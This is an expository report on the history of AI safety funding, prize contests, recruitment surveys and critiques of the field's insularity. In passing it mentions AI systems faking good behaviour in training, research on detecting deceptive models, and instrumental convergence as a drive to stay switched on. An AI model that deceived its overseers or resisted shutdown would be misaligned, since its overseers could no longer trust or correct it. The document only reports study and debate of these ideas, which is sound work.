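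In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that those beliefs had a large, harmful influence. He believed that long timelines and a low estimate of the danger had controlled the funding until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. His other example was a report in which Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that MIRI would have to address the outlook represented by the two reports if it wanted money. He had an interest in the matter because MIRI was an applicant, but he asked for contrary evidence and offered to change his mind.

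A researcher who had worked at Russell's centre, which Open Philanthropy funded, replied that Yudkowsky was roughly right about what people believed in 2020 but wrong about the effect of those beliefs. The researcher argued that someone who sees a 10% chance that advanced AI will arrive early will often fund work for that case anyway, because help is most urgent then and most likely to matter. The researcher also remembered that a member of Open Philanthropy's staff had declined to give an opinion because the staff didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this secret. If that memory is accurate, the published forecasts were an incomplete guide to what influenced grants. These recollections can't settle how beliefs about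 timelines affected grants without records of the applications that Open Philanthropy turned down.

### The Future Fund's $1.5 million prizes

In September 2022 a second large funder, the Future Fund, offered prizes for criticism of its beliefs about AI. The fund gave away money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its head, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Open Philanthropy and relied heavily on its reports. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, 2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's views. Beckstead wrote that the fund might be wrong to worry about AI, not worried enough, or worried about the wrong part of the problem, and that finding out could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

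The largest prizes depended on three probabilities. Beckstead used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Starting probability | Moved to these levels: $500,000 | Moved past these levels: $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
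| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Lowering the probability from 15% to 7% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely if the danger is not real as if it is. Lowering it to 3% takes evidence nearly 6 times as likely if the danger is not real, while raising it to 75% takes evidence 17 times as likely if the danger is real. An optimist therefore needed much weaker evidence than a pessimist to win $1.5 million on the first claim.

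The fund also promised $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the three questions and the same amount for a standard critique. Beckstead named *Superintelligence*, Cotra's forecast and *The Most Important Century* as models for the reference. His examples of critiques included Karnofsky's 2012 post, though Karnofsky had since changed his mind.

The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and one commenter on the announcement thought it odd to spend so much on changing one person's mind. Others pointed out that the thresholds discouraged balanced work, because an entrant with evidence on both sides would do better to present only one side. They suggested paying for each shift in proportion to its size. A defender of the thresholds answered that a shift a tenth as large is worth only about a hundredth as much, because it changes fewer decisions and improves each one less.

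Commenters worried more about bias. The fund did not promise to read every entry and planned to rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones. Several commenters predicted that sceptics from outside effective altruism would struggle to get noticed. One cited an earlier Open Philanthropy competition in which half the winners had attracted almost no attention on the forum and would have been easy to miss if the judges had not read everything. Beckstead had already accepted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. A separate panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting short-term events, could therefore award money that the fund had refused.

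FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before anyone could find out how well this would work. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote in a note added to the announcement that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, partly so that people who had started essays for the Future Fund would publish them. It offered $225,000 for essays on two questions, the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. According to Open Philanthropy, the judges' own answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised points that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

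Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners from 135 entries.

| Author | Prize | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Interest rates would be higher if markets expected transformative AI within 30 years |
| Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI abilities to outrun safety training suddenly |
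| Wheaton | $37,500 | AI systems are very unlikely to learn by default to fake good behaviour in training |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | The record of comparable events gives a starting estimate of the risk |
| Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained only to imitate people is probably safe |
| Bates | $25,000 | Uncertainty about each step makes low-risk futures more likely than average estimates imply |

A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and experts tried to change one another's minds about existential risks. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Schukraft, who organised the contest, called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

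When a reader asked how far the funder had changed its views, Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had no single view, and that he wouldn't interpret the winning essays as "collectively moving our views a ton". He said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical about the risk than the judges, because the judges were looking for the best challenges.

This makes it hard to claim that the judges simply rewarded agreement. But the judges all worked for the funder, and they could still have favoured opponents who shared their methods and vocabulary. The organisers had considered outside judges but decided against them because the aim was to change the staff's own thinking. Five of the six winners wrote about the size of the risk, which disappointed Ted Sanders, an entrant who had written about timelines.

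An essay that did not win is a better test of their judgement. One reader of the results listed Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreements with Bio Anchors that lead to shorter timelines* among work that deserved more discussion. Hobbhahn had argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and Alexander now identifies that assumption as her main error. The judges instead gave a first prize to the argument that investors did not expect AGI for decades, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of it. Sanders defended the winning essay, arguing that investors have a strong financial reason to be right, so their doubts were some evidence against AGI arriving soon, even though they might be wrong. The choice looks worse in hindsight than it was, but it suggests that the contest missed the criticism that would have helped the funder most.

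The best reply to the charge of bias is that Open Philanthropy published its reasoning, so anyone could criticize it, whether or not they won a prize. Hobbhahn could correct Cotra's assumption about algorithms because she had published the number and admitted how little work she had put into it. Open Philanthropy also commissioned and published outside reviews of its reports. In a review of Tom Davidson's report on explosive economic growth, the economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of such growth near zero. Davidson answered the reviewers publicly and still disagreed with several of them.

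Open Philanthropy was transparent about the forecasts but not about the judging. Mowshowitz complained that without the judges' reasons, nobody could tell which points in the winning essays had impressed them and which they had rejected, so most of the effort would go to waste. Stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy would pay for disagreement comes from two grants it recommended in December 2022 for the Forecasting Research Institute's later work. The grants were worth $6.3 million over three years, 28 times the prize money for the six essays.

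### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, and since then the funder has put more emphasis on speed. In February 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas, including ways to detect deceptive behaviour in language models. Its largest grants have also grown, and the $160 million for Resolution is about 29 times the grant that launched Russell's centre. The current head of AI safety grantmaking, who uses the systems every day, has much more direct evidence than Karnofsky had in 2014, when he had to judge the danger largely by how experts reacted to a book.

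## Forums, blogs and career advice as routes into the field

Karnofsky's change of mind affected what Open Philanthropy funded. Many of the people who took the jobs it funded had come across the idea of dangerous AI years earlier, on a forum, a blog or a careers website. Open Philanthropy surveyed people in and around the field in 2020 and 2023 to find out what had influenced them.

### What recruits were reading

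Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays, known as the Sequences, between 2006 and 2009, and LessWrong opened in 2009 to host them. Most are about how to weigh evidence using probabilities, recognize common mistakes in reasoning, and notice when you are defending a belief for bad reasons. In others, he argues that a very intelligent machine would not share human values unless its makers knew how to give it those values. Readers who came to trust him on reasoning may have been more willing to believe him about AI.

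Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* free online between 2010 and 2015. In this fan fiction, a scientist raises Harry, who runs experiments to find out how magic works. AI hardly comes into the story, but many readers went on to LessWrong.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, has blogged since 2013, first at Slate Star Codex and then at its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He covers medicine, politics and science as well as AI, so many of his readers come for subjects other than AI. In January 2015 Tim Urban explained superintelligence to a general audience in two long, illustrated articles on his blog Wait But Why, drawing on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

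80,000 Hours, founded in 2011, is named after the approximate number of hours in a career. It publishes guides to global problems and careers, lists jobs, advises people one to one, and has run a podcast of long interviews since 2017. It could help LessWrong readers who had become worried about AI but didn't know what to do about it, by suggesting jobs and introducing them to people who already did them.

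### Who took the 2020 survey

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy ran the first survey between September and November 2020 to help them choose which recruitment projects to fund. They were interested in longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they sent most invitations to people whose careers they or their advisers expected to do an unusual amount of good. Some of these people worked on AI safety and others on preventing pandemics or expanding effective altruism, so the results cover more than AI safety.

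The advisers were well-connected people in each field. Rose and Zabel asked them to name people they had become aware of since about mid-2017, to learn which projects were working at the time. The rough bar for naming someone was that the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field.

Rose and Zabel invited 242 people to take the survey, and 217 replied. Each respondent received $200 for filling in a form that probably took about three hours. Rose (2021) reports in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities, and that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

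### From answers to scores

Rose measured influence in four ways:

1. Top factors: respondents wrote down anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They then chose the four most important, which produced 867 answers in all.
2. Mentions: Rose counted how many respondents named each person, organisation or text anywhere in those notes.
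3. Impact points: respondents rated a list of 34 organisations, texts and discussion groups. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Nobody could use either extreme more than three times.
4. Top influences: respondents named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

Rose also calculated a version of each measure weighted by advisers' estimates of the value of each respondent's career. One person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with a weight of 50. Rose stressed that these weights were guesses.

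A respondent with a weight of 50 might give "supportive family", "curiosity", "finding 80,000 Hours" and "reading Yudkowsky and Bostrom" as their top four factors. 80,000 Hours would then get one listing, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom would get half a listing each. Yudkowsky's half listing is about 0.06% of the 867 answers. Counting mentions instead adds one respondent each for Yudkowsky, Bostrom and 80,000 Hours.

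Next she sees the list of 34. She ticks "helped a lot" for Yudkowsky's writing, which earns it 10 points, and "helped" for Bostrom, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, which earn 3 each. She ticks both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for LessWrong, and Rose averages −1 and 3 to get 1 point. She chooses Yudkowsky, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy as her three top influences. Bostrom was among her top factors earlier, but she has replaced him with Open Philanthropy, a funder she didn't think of until she saw its name.

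With her weight applied, Yudkowsky's 10 points become 500. A respondent with a weight of 200 who ticked only "helped" for the philosopher Peter Singer would give him 600 points. The weighted scores therefore depend heavily on the advisers' opinion of how much each respondent matters.

### What the respondents credited

Across the measures, organisations received 60–70% of the credit given to listed items, texts 20–30%, and discussion groups 10–20%. In the top-factor answers, which also included personal contacts, organisations received about 40%, specific people 30%, texts 15%, and discussion groups 10%.

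These shares cover only the 38% of top-factor answers that named a specific person, organisation, text or group. Texts therefore made up about 6% of all the factors respondents listed, which also included things like a medical degree or a generally altruistic outlook. This figure probably understates commentary's total share, because 80,000 Hours counts as an organisation even when someone only read its website or listened to its podcast.

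The writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer scored consistently high, as did 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. LessWrong did slightly less well, scoring high on only some measures. Wait But Why was not on the list of items, and only a few respondents said it had been important to them.

Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few projects had more than 100 times as much effect as the rest. The highest-scoring items received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring, and none received more than 10% of the total. This counts against the idea that one book or website accounted for most of the recruitment.

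Rose also classified how people had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's work on existential risk. Roughly a quarter credited a friend, partner or relative, and another person was involved in 36% of cases. Only about 2% mentioned a podcast, while about 4% mentioned a class at school or university, which was more than mentioned either Bostrom's work or Alexander's blog. Bostrom's writing still scored among the highest for importance, so it seems to have mattered mostly to people who had already heard of the ideas elsewhere.

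### How far to trust the answers

Rose and Zabel asked whether something else would have had a similar effect, but they did not adjust the published scores for this, so the scores record credit rather than counterfactual influence.

Open Philanthropy also had an interest in the results, because it funded many of the organisations on the list. Some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at those organisations, and leaders of several of them commented on the questions. Respondents who had a grant from Open Philanthropy, or hoped for one, knew its staff would see their names alongside their answers. The high response rate doesn't correct for any of this, because it only measures how many people on a hand-picked list replied.

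Prompting affected the rankings. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered from memory, and Rose suggested ignoring its ranking. Among 50 respondents he examined closely, about 20% contradicted themselves by choosing something from the list over an organisation, text or group they had earlier put among their top factors. Famous authors probably gain from prompting too, though unprompted answers also favour them over conversations that respondents have forgotten. Rose recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

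People who read the same texts and walked away are almost entirely missing from the survey, as Rose acknowledged. Respondents reported negative feelings and negative effects more often for items connected with LessWrong and its community than for the others, though some of these items still scored well overall. Because these respondents had stayed, the share who disliked LessWrong could be much higher among everyone who ever opened it.

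The survey was also slow to pick up change, so it is not a sound basis for judging what recruits people now. Half of the respondents had first heard of the ideas by about 2015, and Rose thought most of the effects they reported had happened between 2015 and 2018.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. Asya Bergal, who helps run the funder's grants for recruitment and training, published a table in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* showing how often respondents named each influence, unprompted, among their top four. The table leaves out most of the training programmes.

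| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| Karnofsky's blog | 5 | 2% |

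MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, and Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. The six authors in the table and Karnofsky's blog together received 106 mentions, about 8% of the 1,316 answers that 329 people could have given. This share is close to the 6% for texts in 2020, although the two samples and sets of categories differ. Yudkowsky received 35% of the 106 mentions.

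*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that the funder found survey respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, and that knowing who ran the survey may have influenced their answers. Most of the effects respondents described dated from 2020 to 2022, before the surge of public interest that followed ChatGPT.

Bergal also asked several people in AI safety how they had entered the field. She calls the selection cherry-picked, but unlike the scores, the stories show the order of events. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, read the Harry Potter story at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. Years later he expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could explore the field without committing his life to it, and put him in touch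 with people working in AI safety. He then did three internships, after which Anthropic offered him a job.

Marius Hobbhahn, the critic of Cotra's forecast, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Asked what had mattered most, he named people who already took AI safety seriously, personal grants, and a training programme called MATS. He says his research organisation, Apollo, would not exist without MATS. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, read the Harry Potter story and LessWrong at school, but didn't expect advanced AI soon until he came back to the idea through effective altruism around 2020.

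In all three cases, the career change came years after the reading and followed contact with people in the field. Bergal suspects that people who have followed the subject online in a detached way come to see a new career as a real possibility by meeting others at a similar stage. She also thinks a programme or event can be useful without being outstanding, but doesn't think this is true of writing. This is a funder's impression, but it fits the surveys, in which most of the credit given to texts went to a few authors.

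### What training programmes record

Training programmes can ask people how they heard of them while the memory is fresh. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) analysed applications to one of BlueDot Impact's online AI safety courses. About 60% of the people accepted had come on someone's recommendation. The largest identifiable sources were the effective altruism community, with 20% of accepted participants, and 80,000 Hours, with 15%. Another 8% came through search engines, and 5% came through several smaller sources, including MATS and two makers of online videos.

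The sources also differed in how their applicants fared:

| Source | Accepted | High-quality final project |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | 0% |

These differences could mean that LessWrong and 80,000 Hours attract more capable people. Jones suggested that the acceptance rates could also differ because these sites' readers were more likely to share BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety. The projects are slightly better evidence of ability, since participants completed them after the course taught everyone the same material. But direct relevance to AI safety was one of the marking criteria, and Jones pointed out that LessWrong users were already used to doing small research projects and writing them up. BlueDot's judgement of applicants was also unreliable, since those it rated most highly were hardly more likely than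 the rest to produce a high-quality project (14% against 12%).

Applicants can be vague about how they found BlueDot, even when the memory is recent. Those who said they came "from LinkedIn" might have meant a friend's post or an advertisement. In *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, Jones (2024) traced at least 32% of these applications to BlueDot's paid advertising.

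In one case from May 2026, few people went from reading a post to applying for a course. Jen, a former Google employee, wrote a LinkedIn post urging people who had lost technology jobs to consider AI safety. Her account, *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, reports that the post appeared on screens 118,000 times in 12 days, helped by advertising that BlueDot paid for, and that 2,200 people viewed the article. The post also brought her 27 calls within a day. In a reply to her account, BlueDot counted five course applications that credited the post, though a few more may have followed later.

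BlueDot has also tried to estimate its counterfactual influence. In 2024 it followed up the people who had taken its 2022 alignment course and found that the number working roughly full-time on AI safety had risen from 18 to 123. It estimated that only 20 of the additional 105 would not have been doing so without the course, and believed it had helped the other 85 find good opportunities sooner. Even by its own estimate, BlueDot caused less than a fifth of the increase. If a blog led some of those 20 people to the course, it would share the credit for them.

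*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Because places are limited, an essay that attracts another applicant may only change who gets in. But many fellowships reportedly take fewer people than they have room for, so an exceptional applicant may still increase the number of fellows.

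### Whether the routes have changed

The longest record covers effective altruism as a whole. In a survey from the mid-2010s, LessWrong was among the three most common places where members had first heard of the movement. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that LessWrong's influence had clearly declined, while 80,000 Hours was bringing in 17% of new members. Its *EA Survey 2020* found that 16.5% of that year's new members had come through 80,000 Hours and 15.2% through podcasts. Among people who had joined before 2017, about 3% had come through podcasts. Much of the rise came from Sam Harris's show, which was named by 59% of those who gave details about the podcast. Harris had interviewed MacAskill that year.

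LessWrong's decline as a first introduction to AI safety is compatible with Yudkowsky's high ranking in the 2023 survey. People can read him after hearing about AI safety elsewhere, and some who named him had read him as teenagers a decade earlier.

The evidence for AI safety itself is thinner. Bergal believes that many more people came in through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists the organisation's podcast, its video series AI in Context and the forecast *AI 2027* as common first introductions. Neither account includes figures. MATS has described where it advertises, including LessWrong and the 80,000 Hours job board, but the list doesn't show which of these places produced its researchers. Newcomers have probably shifted from forums towards podcasts, video and personal recommendation,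 but it is much less clear whether writing has become less important to the people who go on to take jobs.

### 80,000 Hours turns to advanced AI

80,000 Hours surveys its users every year. In its 2020 survey, it asked podcast listeners, readers and people it had advised whether it had influenced what they planned to do with their lives, for better or worse, and used the answers to decide which programmes to expand or cut. Its evaluations in the late 2010s scored the career changes people reported by their estimated impact. This scoring gives more credit for moving people into whatever 80,000 Hours considers most important, so the results can't show whether its priorities are right.

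In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people work on the arrival of AGI. It had ranked AI among the most pressing problems for years, and its staff now thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030. Its articles on other problems would stay online, but most new work would be about AI.

Some people in effective altruism objected that the movement was losing its best way to bring in people drawn to global poverty or animal welfare. Before the decision, a former donor had already complained, in a comment on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, that 80,000 Hours put AI so far above other causes that it commonly pushed people away from paths that were valuable on other views. The donor accepted that its influence was tremendous but did not think this made it good. Defenders had answered that 80,000 Hours also introduced people to effective altruism in general and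 helped them stay involved whichever cause they chose.

That answer became weaker once 80,000 Hours narrowed its work. The reply in 2025 was instead that a small organisation has to choose, that very few people were preparing for AGI given the stakes, and that other groups could advise people on other causes. The strength of this reply depends mostly on how likely AGI is by 2030. If AGI by then is a serious possibility, advice that treats all causes alike could waste the few years in which new recruits would help most, but if AGI is decades away, some people will have given up useful careers in public health for a field that could have waited.

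The field's largest funder helped these priorities reach a wider audience. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — General Support (October 2023)* records two grants worth $4.25 million, and Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (October 2023)* records another $2.4 million for marketing and advertising. Some of the people who found 80,000 Hours in the following years had therefore seen an advertisement that Open Philanthropy paid for. When they later credit 80,000 Hours in a survey, their answers also reflect the funder's decision to promote it.

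The same donor also said that 80,000 Hours was probably more responsible than any other organisation for effective altruists now working to make AI more capable. MATS has answered a similar accusation by pointing out that most of its researchers already had or were taking advanced degrees in machine learning or related subjects, and would probably have gone into AI anyway. This defence applies less well to 80,000 Hours, which also advises people with plans outside AI, such as Nanda, who was heading for a job in finance.

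## Whether the field talks mainly to itself

Many respondents to Open Philanthropy's surveys had read the same few authors and met through the same groups. Critics argue that people in such a field mostly hear their own opinions repeated. Since 2024, researchers have looked for evidence of this by examining the field's institutions, mapping who writes papers with whom, and asking other AI experts what they know and believe.

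To tell an echo chamber from ordinary specialisation, we can ask whether strong objections from outsiders reach the group, whether people can raise them without risking jobs or grants, and whether members give up beliefs that turn out to be wrong. Heart surgeons mostly write papers with each other, but few people would call heart surgery an echo chamber. If a technique doesn't work, patients die, and anaesthetists, statisticians and regulators notice.

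AI safety researchers have fewer outcomes to check their beliefs against than surgeons do. Some of their claims turn out to be wrong within a few years, as Cotra's assumption about algorithms did. But their central claim concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a mistaken belief about it could last for a long time. The same degree of isolation is therefore more dangerous in AI safety than in surgery.

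### Four practices that could reinforce one another

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues set out the charge in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They describe people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads forum papers on how to make the models safer. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her decisions is also influencing companies, universities and governments.

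The study is qualitative. Ahmed explained on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink* that the group started with the FTX Future Fund and looked at the disciplines and institutions of people who did AI safety work. Most came from computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same blogs and the same books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. The group also studied 80,000 Hours and its job board. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, announced the research together with a companion project on alignment researchers' daily work.

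Ahmed and her co-authors focus on four practices: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. These could strengthen one another without anyone having to persuade a person who doubts the forecasts. For example, a careers adviser might recommend AI safety because of a forecast that advanced AI is close. The new recruit writes a paper that cites the forecast to explain why the problem is urgent, and posts it on a forum, where other people build on it within days and without peer review. A funder who reads the forum then offers a prize for work on the same problem, which attracts more recruits.

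They argue that the community's ideas spread because its members take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said the community's influence on the media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective". In the same interview Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, claimed that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. On Overthink, Ahmed added that the community has its own think tanks and polling organisations, and that the polling organisations' statistics about public fear of AI reach journalists and officials.

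However, taking a job or grant doesn't show that someone adopted the beliefs behind it, and some of the best evidence that some people didn't comes from the critics themselves. Ahmed told Hendrix that some professors had used Future Fund money to get a term off teaching, without looking into the ideas behind it. She also kept meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise and told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Émile Torres, another contributor to the issue and a harsh critic of the AI companies' founding ideas, said that many employees don't share those ideas or don't know about them.

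The study describes ways beliefs could spread and harden, but doesn't measure how strongly they do. Most academic fields also recruit students, publish papers and award prizes, so a comparison with one of them would have helped. The prize competitions fit the argument least well, because most winners of Open Philanthropy's contest were more sceptical about the risk than the judges were.

Ahmed has a stronger point about disclosure. A philosopher asked her whether people in AI safety declare their funding and connections, as researchers with tobacco money have to. She replied that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down links to effective altruism. If this is common, a minister who hears the same advice from a think tank, a university centre and a company employee may think three independent sources agree.

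The critics' own publishing process was also rather closed. Jenna Burrell, the other editor, told Hendrix that she had looked for papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors then peer-reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had complained that some of the papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. The editors thought computer scientists were discouraging criticism of their own community. They may be right, but AI safety researchers give a similar reason for publishing on their own forums, and in both cases sympathetic reviewers are less likely to find mistakes.

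### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions and a lack of accountability for them. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search followed by a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject. They linked every pair of coauthors, excluding people with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field.

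If safety and ethics authors had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 51%. Part of this apparently large gap comes from the method, because Roytburg and Miller labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers, including the co-authored papers counted as links. Suppose a fairness researcher with one earlier paper writes a second with a safety researcher, and the new paper contains many safety keywords. The fairness researcher may then be labelled a safety researcher, and the link would count as one between two safety researchers.

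Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their labelling rule makes this impossible. If someone with a purely safety record had written a paper with someone whose record was purely ethics, the joint paper would have changed at least one of their labels. The links between the two sides must therefore involve some of the authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the 4,564 in the network. It is hard to call safety sealed off from ethics when half of the network's regular authors have used the vocabulary of both.

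In the version published in 2026, Roytburg and Miller also report that a few well-connected people connect the two sides. The 5% of authors with the most links lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so nearly all of this comes from the overall shape of the network. They found a clearer difference in distance. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

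These results are compatible with ordinary specialisation. Of the links involving safety authors, 73.5% were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of those involving ethics authors were with other ethics authors, so neither side was much more inward-looking than the other. Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and robotics, so it is unclear whether an 83.1% share is unusual. They also acknowledge that people can read and learn from one another without writing papers together.

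They mostly studied a different group from the one that worries Ahmed. Their data contain 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, almost nine times the full-time staff in the 2025 count of AI safety organisations. Many of these authors probably work on topics such as security and robustness, and have never posted on LessWrong. The study also excludes preprints and forum posts, where the smaller community publishes much of its work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who count work on bias as AI safety, would object to the division into two fields.

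### What other AI experts know

If AI safety researchers talk mainly to one another, other AI experts should know little about their ideas. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how well they knew eight technical terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

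One of the terms was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had heard it but knew nothing more. (The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Similarly, 58% had little or no knowledge of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from ordinary machine learning, including 43% who were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, though all respondents knew what a machine learning algorithm was.

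Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and thought that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. People who knew the safety terms were more likely to be in the second cluster:

| Statement | Term | Agreed, among those who knew the term | Agreed, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
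| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Scalable oversight | 15% | 41% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Instrumental convergence | 29% | 41% |

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, AI safety's isolation has left it with opponents whom better communication could win over. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and those who find its premises implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought that others overstated catastrophic risks.

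A small experiment within the survey might have separated these explanations. Severin Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, then presented the nine statements again. None of the texts clearly changed people's minds. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor test of what years of exposure to the field would do.

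The survey provides little evidence about AI safety researchers. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and the averages published for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that had funded the survey. They knew slightly less than other respondents about mainstream machine learning, which might suggest isolation, but seven people are too few to establish it. Field also mostly measured whether the community's ideas had reached outsiders, while a test for an echo chamber would need to measure whether outside objections reach the community.

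### Working outside the universities

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why much of the field grew up outside academia and what it lost by doing so. Transformer, an online publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Until recently, most academics considered research on controlling advanced AI very fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. People who took the subject seriously often had to find jobs and money elsewhere.

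Working outside universities also made AI safety researchers faster and better equipped. Companies have computing power that no university can afford. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Conference reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to review papers. On LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, researchers can get detailed comments while their results are still relevant.

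When the field talks mainly to itself, fewer outsiders check its work. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has listed the reasons that researchers outside universities give for not submitting to machine learning conferences. Some don't know how to write that kind of paper, and others are too busy. Others say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, though people outside that group may also have something to teach them. Even researchers who work on alignment for a living must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, usually by posting on LessWrong first.

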